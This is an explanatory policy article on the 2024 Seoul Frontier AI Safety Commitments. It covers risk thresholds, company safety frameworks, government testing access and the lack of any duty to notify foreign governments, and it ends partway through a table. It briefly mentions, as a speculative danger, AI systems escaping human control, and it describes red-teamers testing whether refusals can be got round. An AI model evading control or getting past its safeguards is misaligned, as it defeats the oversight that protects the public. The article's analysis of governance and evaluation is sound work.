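# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: risk thresholds and the missing duty to inform foreign governments

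## Thresholds and safety pledges before May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made in May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom held in Seoul. Each company agreed to define the point at which severe risks from its models would become intolerable, and to explain what it would do at that point. The text mentions sharing information with a company's home government, that of the country where it has its headquarters. It creates no duty to inform any other government, although people in many countries use the same models. The main ideas in the commitments, and the uncertainty about who should receive which information, date from the year before the summit.

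### Frontier models, evaluations and mitigations

Frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so which models qualify changes over time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that an earlier UK government definition referred to "today's most advanced models" and that the newer wording drops "today's". Their examples were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, which much stronger models have since replaced. The dangers they describe include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help for terrorists seeking biological weapons and, more speculatively, systems that escape human control.

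An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In one common form, red-teaming, testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. They don't always need dangerous material. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Safety Institute (a state body that tests advanced models), explained in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that testers can ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives detailed experimental advice on that virus can do the same for a dangerous one. Irving also warned that evaluations are not yet good enough to rule out all risks.

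A mitigation is a measure that lowers risk. Some mitigations limit how people can use a model, for instance by making it refuse dangerous requests. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Under the "if-then" approach, a company decides in advance that if an evaluation shows a certain dangerous ability, it will put a certain safeguard in place before going further. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained the reason with an analogy in a statement for the UK's 2023 AI summit. If each new model of car had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous power, such as firing a rocket boost, the manufacturer would need frequent checks and a plan for what to do when a check found such a power.

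### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

An if-then rule needs a trigger. One kind of trigger is a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a rule might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Older industries already use such limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

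A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as guide a person without scientific training through making a known biological weapon. Evaluators can test for this ability far more directly than they can estimate the probability of mass death. But how much harm follows also depends on how many people try, what else they need and which safeguards could stop them.

A toy calculation shows how the two connect. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success, and a model with the ability in question raises that chance to 3%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. If society will accept an increase of only 0.05, the developer needs mitigations that remove at least three quarters of the added risk. In practice, nobody knows the inputs to this calculation with any confidence.

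For that reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then work out which ability, with which safeguards, would take the risk past the limit. That ability would become the capability threshold. They see advantages in stating the risk limit openly, including that it prevents motivated reasoning about what is acceptable, but they concede that a numerical limit may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. In 2024 they found that companies defined thresholds by capability, without clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. They argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set such limits.

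The choice also affects disclosure. A crossed capability threshold is a fairly definite event, which a company can report to a government soon after the test. A risk estimate is easier to dispute, since another government may reject its assumptions.

Lawmakers have also used compute thresholds, which are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They call it a very imperfect proxy for risk, but developers can measure it easily and forecast it early.

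### First promises in London and Washington

In May 2023 British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and, by TIME's account, got each to agree to let British officials test new models before release. Sunak announced in June that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Officials had not yet worked out what that access would involve. They first asked for the models' weights, which the companies considered unacceptable, partly because giving them to one government would invite requests from many others. The officials dropped the request once it was clear they could run their tests through a chat interface. The two sides also agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and that the testers would not enter classified information.

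In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a broader set of pledges in Washington, which the White House published as *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). They promised internal and external red-teaming, protection for unreleased weights and public reports on major new models, including evaluations of dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to publish them. Pledges that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than anything then on the market. Eight more companies signed in September.

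The pledges contain no thresholds. On information sharing, the companies agreed to "work toward" exchanges "among companies and governments" about dangerous or emergent capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, by setting up or joining a forum. They would also engage with governments, "including the U.S. government", as appropriate. The plural "governments" could include foreign ones, but the pledges don't name any, set a deadline or specify which findings a company must pass on. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet from the same day, the administration had consulted twenty foreign governments on the pledges, including those of the UK, South Korea, France and India.

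### The first company frameworks

Thresholds had a different origin. Companies publish them in safety frameworks, along with their tests, mitigations and decision rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea of such a framework to METR itself, a group that evaluates AI models. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Anthropic credits with the idea.

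The first, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), took effect on 19 September 2023. It dealt with catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company sorted models into AI safety levels, each with its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps its most notable promise was to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to follow the procedures for their level. In *Responsible Scaling*, the policy institute IAPS compared the policy with British guidance and urged Anthropic and its competitors to define risk thresholds that others could verify.

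OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed, both before the Seoul summit. METR (2024) found the same procedure in all three companies' frameworks. Each company tests whether a model is approaching a capability threshold, tightens security and deployment safeguards if it is, and halts development or deployment if the safeguards fall short. The companies were more tentative about accountability, saying they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

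The British government wanted more companies to work this way. Its October 2023 guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, included setting risk thresholds in advance and committing to specific mitigations. At the government's request, seven companies published their safety policies on 27 October. Any foreign official can read in these policies what a company plans to do, but cannot learn from them when a particular model reaches a threshold, which a government would need to know to prepare.

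### The US reporting order

Three days later President Joe Biden turned part of this into an obligation, though towards one government only. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents emergency authority over domestic industry. Developers had to give the federal government, on an ongoing basis:

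- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, with the mitigations they had adopted in response

Until officials settled on a better definition, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion), or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. A company's duty to report a model under this rule therefore depended on the amount of compute used to train it, regardless of whether the model showed dangerous abilities.

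Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The US government would have learned about foreign developers from these reports, but section 4.2 gave foreign governments no equivalent right to learn about American developers.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first collected the reports through a mandatory survey, as Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) describes, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. By October 2024 companies had notified the department of their red-team results, training plans and large clusters, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive* (2024). President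 Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. CIO Dive reports that Trump called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. When the companies signed in Seoul, American developers above the compute threshold were therefore still legally required to report to their own government.

### Bletchley Park

The UK held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a general declaration on AI safety. Ten countries and the European Union, but not China, then endorsed a separate statement on testing, along with leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and France's Mistral.

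In that statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their own countries, both before and after deployment. They would also plan to share the outcomes with "other countries where the frontier AI model will be deployed", where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Of the promises made before Seoul, this came closest to cross-border disclosure, and it was not limited to the countries present. But a foreign government would receive results only if the developer cooperated with testing, the developer's home government made sure the testing happened, and that government then decided that sharing the results was safe and appropriate. The developer itself made no promise to the foreign government.

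No company promised access to a particular model or by a particular date. Sunak nevertheless called the outcome a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release, in the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). In the same release, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful "without more accountability".

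### The dispute over access in spring 2024

In February 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute announced that it had begun testing models before deployment, but didn't name them. In April Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to models before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. In the House of Commons, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, would not confirm which models the institute would test.

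The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the matter in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published a week after the Seoul summit. It said that such a lack of access, "if true", would undermine the institute's mission. The committee asked the government to list the models it had tested and those it had failed to obtain, and to name any developer that had refused access. In the committee's view, a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley.

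The wording of the Bletchley statement makes that doubtful, because the companies recognised the importance of collaborating on tests but accepted no specific duty. The Downing Street promise of "early or priority access" was more concrete, but it covered three companies, not including Meta, and set no deadline.

Later reporting is consistent with Politico's account but does not prove it. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute had tested at least three frontier models before launch, including Google's Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Only Gemini Ultra was released before Politico's article. Google DeepMind is based in London, though its parent company is American. The three developers that had reportedly not given access were American, and the British institute was a foreign authority with little power to require it. This may have contributed to the difference in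 access, but four companies over a few months are weak evidence of a pattern.

The government replied to the MPs in January 2025. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that many details of the institute's work with developers were too commercially sensitive to publish, and it mentions no named refusals. The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that by October 2025 the institute had tested over 30 models, still in "voluntary collaboration" with their developers (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

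## Seoul, May 2024: the thresholds and the steps on crossing them

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

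The full text, in AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs I to V cover risk management, VI covers accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII cover openness towards outsiders. The phrase "They will" introduces the numbered paragraphs, so their main verbs are promises. Other sentences describe only what companies "should" do, and the words "as appropriate" leave a step to judgement. The commitments are voluntary, so even "will" creates no legal duty, but critics can hold a company to a promise more easily than to a recommendation.

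### Assessing the risks

Under paragraph I, signatories commit to assessing the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, always before deployment but only "as appropriate" before and during training. This is a weakness, because a model can do harm before it is released. The UK government's October 2023 guidance had urged companies to put resources into assessments before development, on the grounds that a high-risk model might leak or be stolen. A Seoul signatory could run its first serious tests on a finished model and still argue that it had complied.

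The assessment should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the mitigations work against foreseeable misuse. It should also consider evaluation results "as appropriate", including those from independent testers, home governments and other bodies those governments choose. The companies did not agree in this paragraph to allow any outside testing.

### Thresholds for intolerable risk

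The central promise is in Paragraph II, where each signatory commits to setting out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also commits to assessing whether a model has crossed those thresholds and monitoring how close it is to doing so.

These intolerable-risk thresholds need not be capability thresholds. A definition at the end of the text allows companies to use a model's abilities, risk estimates, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model or other relevant factors, separately or together. For biological weapons, a company could adopt any of these rules:

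- **Capability:** the model can guide a novice through every step of making a known pathogen.
- **Risk estimate:** the model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack by more than a stated amount.
- **Safeguards:** the model has dangerous knowledge, and expert testers can get round its refusals within a day.
- **Deployment context:** the company plans to publish the weights of a model that it would consider acceptable only behind its own filters.

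The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes another type of threshold, based on outcomes, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A company lists the outcomes it considers intolerable, writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to bring them about, and tests whether the model would "uniquely enable" any of them. The Seoul list does not mention training compute, though the words "other relevant risk factors" might cover it. Most companies have since chosen capability thresholds, which METR found in nine of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025.

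The remaining demands in paragraph II are all things that companies "should" do. They should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", an undefined term, including their home governments as appropriate. The thresholds should also be in line with relevant international agreements that the home government has joined, so two companies with identical models but different home governments could be expected to respect different agreements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) connects the idea of an intolerable risk with arms control, where treaties prohibit chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines outright instead of managing the risk.

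Companies should also explain how they decided on their thresholds and give specific examples of when their models would pose an intolerable risk. An official in another country could use these examples to check whether a threshold that sounds strict would cover the case that most worries that country. A company that published its thresholds without outside input, an explanation or examples would not have done everything it "should", but it would still have kept its firm promise to set them.

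### Mitigations and the steps on a crossing

Paragraph III requires a company to explain how it will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within its thresholds. These include changes to the model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights. The text sets no standard for that security, and it is of little use to a company that releases its weights openly. As the UK government had warned, nobody can recall an openly released model, and users may be able to remove its safeguards. Such a company therefore has to decide before release whether the risk is tolerable.

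Paragraph IV covers what happens on a crossing. Put in order, the steps are:

1. The company sets out in advance an explicit process that it intends to follow if a model's risks "meet or exceed" a threshold. A model that exactly reaches the threshold has therefore crossed it.
2. When a crossing occurs, the company applies its mitigations and assesses the residual risk.
3. It develops and deploys the model further only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below the threshold.
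4. In the extreme, if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

The third step is awkward for a company that uses capability thresholds. A filter that blocks dangerous requests doesn't change what the model is able to do, so a model above a capability threshold stays above it. The company therefore needs a separate standard for residual risk, such as how often testers still get dangerous help despite the filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, describes a similar two-stage approach as common in company frameworks. Developers evaluate capabilities before mitigation, then analyse the residual risk or write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The Seoul text lets each company decide what is safe enough.

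The promise not to develop or deploy attracted the most attention. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until they can make them safe. He added that regulation would have to accompany the voluntary promises. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, called the thresholds "red lines". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the promise "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing an emergency ahead of commercial pressure to deploy.

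The text supports that reading, since it covers development as well as deployment and uses the verb "commit". But the promise takes effect only when a company concludes that mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds. A company that expects to have a working safeguard in a few months could continue training in the meantime and say it was still looking for one. Paragraph IV also does not explicitly require companies to withdraw a model already in use. The October 2023 guidance had covered that case, suggesting that companies prepare to reduce access to deployed models and warn customers that this might happen.

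The steps do not include telling anyone that a threshold has been crossed. UK government guidance published seven months earlier had included this at two points. A company would inform "relevant government authorities" when a model met a risk threshold, along with the mitigations it proposed, and would inform them again before deployment, once it had applied the mitigations and reassessed the risk. The guidance defined these authorities as national or intergovernmental bodies with a suitable mandate, so they could be outside the company's home country. The guidance offered options and was not binding. Paragraphs II to IV of the Commitments contain counterparts to its thresholds, its residual-risk check and a version of its pause, but not to its notice to governments. Paragraphs VII and VIII cover transparency in general, without tying it to the crossing of a threshold.

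### Investment and internal accountability

Paragraph V requires signatories to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments, but does not specify a sum or a number of staff. They should have processes for checking whether mitigations remain adequate and for identifying new ones. They also promise to contribute to best practice, international standards and the science of risk assessment, and to take all three into account.

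In paragraph VI, the companies commit to following paragraphs I to V, including by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources. This strengthens those commitments, since a company that wrote a process for responding to a crossed threshold and then ignored it would be breaking paragraph VI. However, accountability is internal, and no outside body is responsible for checking compliance or has the power to punish a breach.

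An early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, doubted how much companies would achieve under the commitments. In its view, good frameworks "probably require the right spirit to be implemented well", and most signatories employed nobody to evaluate dangerous capabilities. It added that people might not notice if a company published an essentially meaningless framework.

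### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A US developer tests its models on 100 practical tasks in virology. It sets its threshold score at 70 because it judges that a model able to complete that many tasks would, without safeguards, help novices enough to make the risk intolerable. It also sets an alert score of 50. The Seoul text does not require an alert score, but a company needs something like it to monitor how close a model is to the threshold. The British guidance had similarly recommended lower "buffer thresholds" so that companies would have mitigations in place before a model reached the most worrying level.

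The developer then tests three successive models.

| Model | Score | Position | Main clause | What the developer has promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | Below the alert score | I and II | To assess the risks before release and check the distance to the threshold |
| B | 61 | Between the two scores | II, on monitoring | To keep track of how close the model is; any extra safeguards at this stage depend on its own framework |
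| C | 74 | Above the threshold score | IV | To follow its process for crossings, and to continue only if the residual risk would stay below the threshold |

Paragraphs I to VI do not oblige the developer to inform anyone, at home or abroad, about any of the three models. A warning might be most useful for model B. Its score is 19 points higher than model A's and only 9 below the threshold, so the developer has good reason to expect that its next model will cross it. A government that learned this from the developer would have some months to prepare, rather than having to wait for whatever the company chose to publish.

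When model C crosses the threshold, the developer adds a filter and hires a red team to try to get dangerous help from the model despite it. The testers succeed on 12 of the 100 tasks. If the developer decided beforehand that up to 20 successes were tolerable, the model meets the condition in paragraph IV for this kind of misuse, and the developer may deploy it. If the testers had succeeded on 35, the developer would have had to improve the filter and test again. If nothing could bring the figure down to 20, the promise not to develop or deploy the model would apply.

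The filter would not protect against a thief who copied the weights. Under paragraph III, the developer must also explain how it will secure the weights, and it should include the chance of theft when it judges the residual risk.

### Companies as judges in their own case

Suppose the same developer had set its threshold at 80. Model C, just as capable and dangerous, would then fall between the two scores, and the developer could release it without triggering paragraph IV. Nothing in paragraph II rules out 80. In *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the law firm Freshfields reads the clause as referring to risks that the company itself deems intolerable. That fits the rest of the commitments, which allow outsiders to contribute but give them no power to reject a threshold.

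A company is poorly placed to make this choice alone. Koessler and colleagues point out that anyone setting an acceptable level of risk has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how to handle uncertainty about both, and decide how much the cost of mitigation should count. The company gets much of the benefit of a release and pays for the mitigations, while people who never dealt with it may suffer the harm. Some of them will live in countries whose governments had no part in setting the threshold.

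Companies could also end up with thresholds that nobody can compare. Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese research centre, said in the British press release that thresholds needed to be "interoperable" across companies and countries, but the commitments contain no mechanism for making them so. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27 countries and the European Union announced at the same summit that they meant to define thresholds themselves before the meeting in France.

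The company also decides whether a crossing has happened. Paragraph IV allows companies to continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Companies have an incentive to find that no crossing has occurred, because a crossing leads to expensive safeguards or a halt. Anthropic later acknowledged this problem in its own policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports the company's argument that its higher thresholds would have triggered such costly measures that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them.

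Even a company that resists this temptation may be unable to tell whether its models have crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it was substantially uncertain whether they had passed them. The models did well enough on most quick biology tests that the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. In such cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. This is some evidence that a company can judge its own models cautiously, although Anthropic said those safeguards came at a reasonable cost, which may not be true of the next set.

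The Seoul definition guards against vague thresholds: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A score of 70 out of 100 on a sound test meets this standard, while a rule against models that are "too dangerous" does not. But the definition does not say who should be able to make the assessment. The British guidance had been more exact, recommending specific, testable observations on which several observers with the same information would agree. If only the company has the test results, even a clear threshold is of limited use to everyone else.

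The industry also found this standard hard to meet. In February 2025, nine months after the summit, the Frontier Model Forum still listed as an open question how to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### The immaturity of the science

Defenders of the text can reply that the science in 2024 was not advanced enough to support fixed numbers. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable history, their systems may fail in new ways, and the harm depends on how people and institutions react. A common numerical threshold might have been arbitrary from the start, or wrong within a year. In the British press release, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and OpenAI's Anna Makanju praised the room for revision for similar reasons.

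Later descriptions of the field support this defence. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, called such frameworks "novel and rapidly developing", and in September 2026 *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described intolerable-risk thresholds as an emerging area. The post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* expressed doubt that companies would carry out their promises well, but it accepted part of the defence. It called the location of a threshold and the adequacy of the mitigations "absolutely crucial" but hard to evaluate or set commitments about.

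The argument is a good explanation for the missing numbers but a poor one for the missing procedures. A company does not need better science to get an outside opinion on its threshold, or to write to a government when its own test shows that a model has crossed it. The British guidance described the science of evaluation as nascent but still included consulting outsiders and notifying governments.

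Uncertainty can also be a reason for more caution. Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend thresholds with safety margins large enough to absorb errors in estimating and mitigating risk. They would rather set "good, not perfect" thresholds early than wait for complete data. In the invented example, a developer that thought its test might be wrong by ten points would set the threshold at 60 instead of 70. Model B, which scored 61, would then have crossed it.

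### Permission to revise

The preamble also states that, because the science is evolving, companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future". A company that changes its approach will explain the change and the reasons for it in public updates.

How much a company may change depends on the meaning of "approaches". On a narrow reading, it may replace a test or change a threshold but must keep the promises themselves. The words in brackets support a broader reading, because they make everything in the eight paragraphs part of the approach, including the promise not to develop or deploy. Only the outcomes would then be fixed, and the one governing these paragraphs is just that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". On that reading, a signatory could drop the promise not to develop or deploy, the strongest in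 the text, provided it published its reasons and still managed the risks effectively.

Anthropic had called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund found that the February 2026 revision removed this language and with it the implied promise to pause. The revision also turned protection of model weights against theft by state-level attackers into a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

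Anthropic published its reasons, as the preamble requires. The scientific reason was that its thresholds were ambiguous. The others were a political climate opposed to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. The company also argued that if it slowed down while its competitors did not, less responsible developers might take the lead. The preamble mentions only the state of the science as grounds for flexibility but does not expressly exclude others.

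Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the change, but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not have followed. Losing the pause promise worried them less because they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and because the promise had always been conditional, with an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They remain concerned that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

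On the narrow reading, the new policy is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, but on the broader one, Anthropic did what the preamble required by explaining itself in public. The commitments give nobody the authority to decide which reading is correct. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July 2026, so a foreign official who plans around a published threshold has to check every few weeks that it still applies.

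## Seoul, May 2024: whom the companies agreed to tell

When a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer knows first and may be the only one who knows for a while. The three sentences of paragraphs VII and VIII of the Seoul text set out what the companies agreed to tell everyone else. They come under the aim of being "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments".

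### Publicity and its exceptions

In paragraph VII, the companies promise that they "will" provide "public transparency on the implementation" of paragraphs I to VI. Those paragraphs cover testing a model against its thresholds (II) and responding when it crosses one (IV), so a company whose model crossed a threshold would have to give the public some account of it, even if the company added safeguards and carried on. But the company could give that account at any time, and a few lines in the following year's report might be enough.

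A company may withhold information insofar as publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It is unclear whether the quoted phrase applies to both exceptions or only to commercial secrets. If it applies only to commercial secrets, any increase in risk, however small, is a reason not to publish.

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) applies the proportionality test to commercial secrets. The paper lists eight kinds of information that a company could release before a large training run, including the run's dates, computing power and training data, and whether the company expects the model to approach a threshold. This information would help cyber agencies, police forces and schools prepare, but it could also show competitors what the model cost, how well it will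 perform and when it will come out. For five of the eight kinds, Belfield concludes that somebody must weigh these benefits and drawbacks but does not say which should prevail, and paragraph VII leaves that judgement to the company.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether a company has kept this promise, since they can see only what it publishes. The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* gave OpenAI as an example of a company failing to keep it. OpenAI had just released GPT-4o and said it had evaluated the model and found the risk to be medium or lower. It had not published the evaluations at the time of the post, so readers could not tell how close the model was to being rated above medium.

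### Trusted actors and home governments

For information that they cannot publish, companies "should still share" more detail with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". "Should" is weaker than the earlier "will", and "as appropriate" weakens the commitment further, because a company could tell its home government nothing and say that sharing was not appropriate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most of the twelve companies they studied used wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their own safety frameworks for significant actions like pausing development. They accept that this may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but it limits what outsiders can assess in advance.

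A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, regardless of where it trains its models, where its researchers work or where its customers live. Each company therefore has only one home government, and the European Union is not the home government of any company, because Mistral has its headquarters in France. The Bletchley statement on testing had instead used the countries where a company would deploy the model, which for a popular chatbot could mean most of the world.

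The text contains no definition of a trusted actor. A month before the summit, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, had proposed four criteria for government recipients:

- they can keep highly sensitive information secure
- they have the expertise to understand it
- they have the resources and legal authority to act on it
- they are independent enough to act impartially

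None of these criteria depends on where the developer has its headquarters, and a well-staffed foreign institute could meet them better than an unprepared home government. Kolt and colleagues name the UK's AI Safety Institute as a key recipient alongside several American bodies. They propose sharing evidence of dangerous capabilities with governments, independent experts and other developers that contribute information, but giving details of upcoming training runs only to governments. The Seoul text has no such criteria, so each company decides whom it trusts.

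The "appointed body" is presumably an agency that the home government chooses to receive the information, such as a safety institute. The phrase more naturally means a domestic body, though a government could perhaps appoint a foreign or international one.

### "If at all"

In Paragraph VIII, companies agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and whether the companies follow them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised this as saying that companies should engage outsiders, which is stronger than the wording. As *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* pointed out, companies promise only to explain whether they involve outsiders. A signatory could comply by writing that no government had any part in its assessments.

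The preamble adds a commitment to "work toward information sharing", without saying who would share what with whom. All seven companies that made the July 2023 pledges in Washington also signed in Seoul, and those earlier pledges had mentioned governments and dangerous capabilities. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the older wording into two tests, one for sharing with other companies and one for sharing with government. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), also mentioned information on "advances in frontier capabilities". The Seoul preamble did not cancel these pledges, but it gives an assessor much less to test.

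### What a duty to notify would contain

Governments have written firmer duties for other dangers that cross borders. The *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, has four elements that the Seoul text lacks.

| Element | Nuclear convention | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | An accident that releases or is likely to release radioactive material, and that may affect safety in another state | None |
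| Deadline | "Forthwith" for the first notice, "promptly" for the details | None |
| Named recipient | The states that are or may be physically affected, and the IAEA | The home government, but only as one "trusted actor" and only "as appropriate" |
| Minimum content | Time, place and nature of the accident, its cause and likely course, protective measures and other listed data | "More detailed information" |

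The convention also requires each state to name a contact point that is available at all times. States must pass on the data they have without waiting for the rest, which they add later. The International Health Regulations, in an extract printed by the Council of the EU, set an exact deadline by requiring a state to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event that "may constitute" an international health emergency.

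Both agreements bind states, which must first find out what is happening inside their own borders. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because crossing a risk threshold is not an accident. When a developer finds that its model can help make a pathogen, nobody has been hurt, and the developer may have the model under control. The treaties are better evidence of how to write a duty to inform than of whether governments would accept one for AI.

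*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), published a month after the summit, recommended that the US Congress appoint a coordinator to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to the agencies able to respond. The reports would include all evaluations for such capabilities and their results, the mitigations in place or planned, and the computing power used, but would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, so the coordinator would not hold the secrets that competitors most want. The proposal called for deadlines and cited two American precedents from cybersecurity: 72 hours for operators of critical infrastructure and one hour for federal agencies. It estimated that an office handling between 100 and 1,000 reports a year would cost about $8 million annually. The scheme covered reporting to the US government, but it listed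 foreign governments among those that may need the information and said that lawyers would have to work out how to share it.

The duty to report could also begin before a model reaches the threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a hypothetical government-led project, recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that developers must report and those that would trigger a pause. In the invented example from the previous section, a duty to report at the alert score would have covered model B and warned the recipient one model in advance. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, notification is valuable because it gives regulators time to prepare for possible incidents.

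The Seoul text does not require a company to promptly alert anyone, including its home government or foreign governments, when a model crosses a risk threshold. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* was still recommending mandatory reporting of AI capabilities to governments. It warned that without such reporting, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

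### The signatories by home government

Even this weak recommendation to inform a home government applied to only six governments when the companies signed.

| Home government | Original signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
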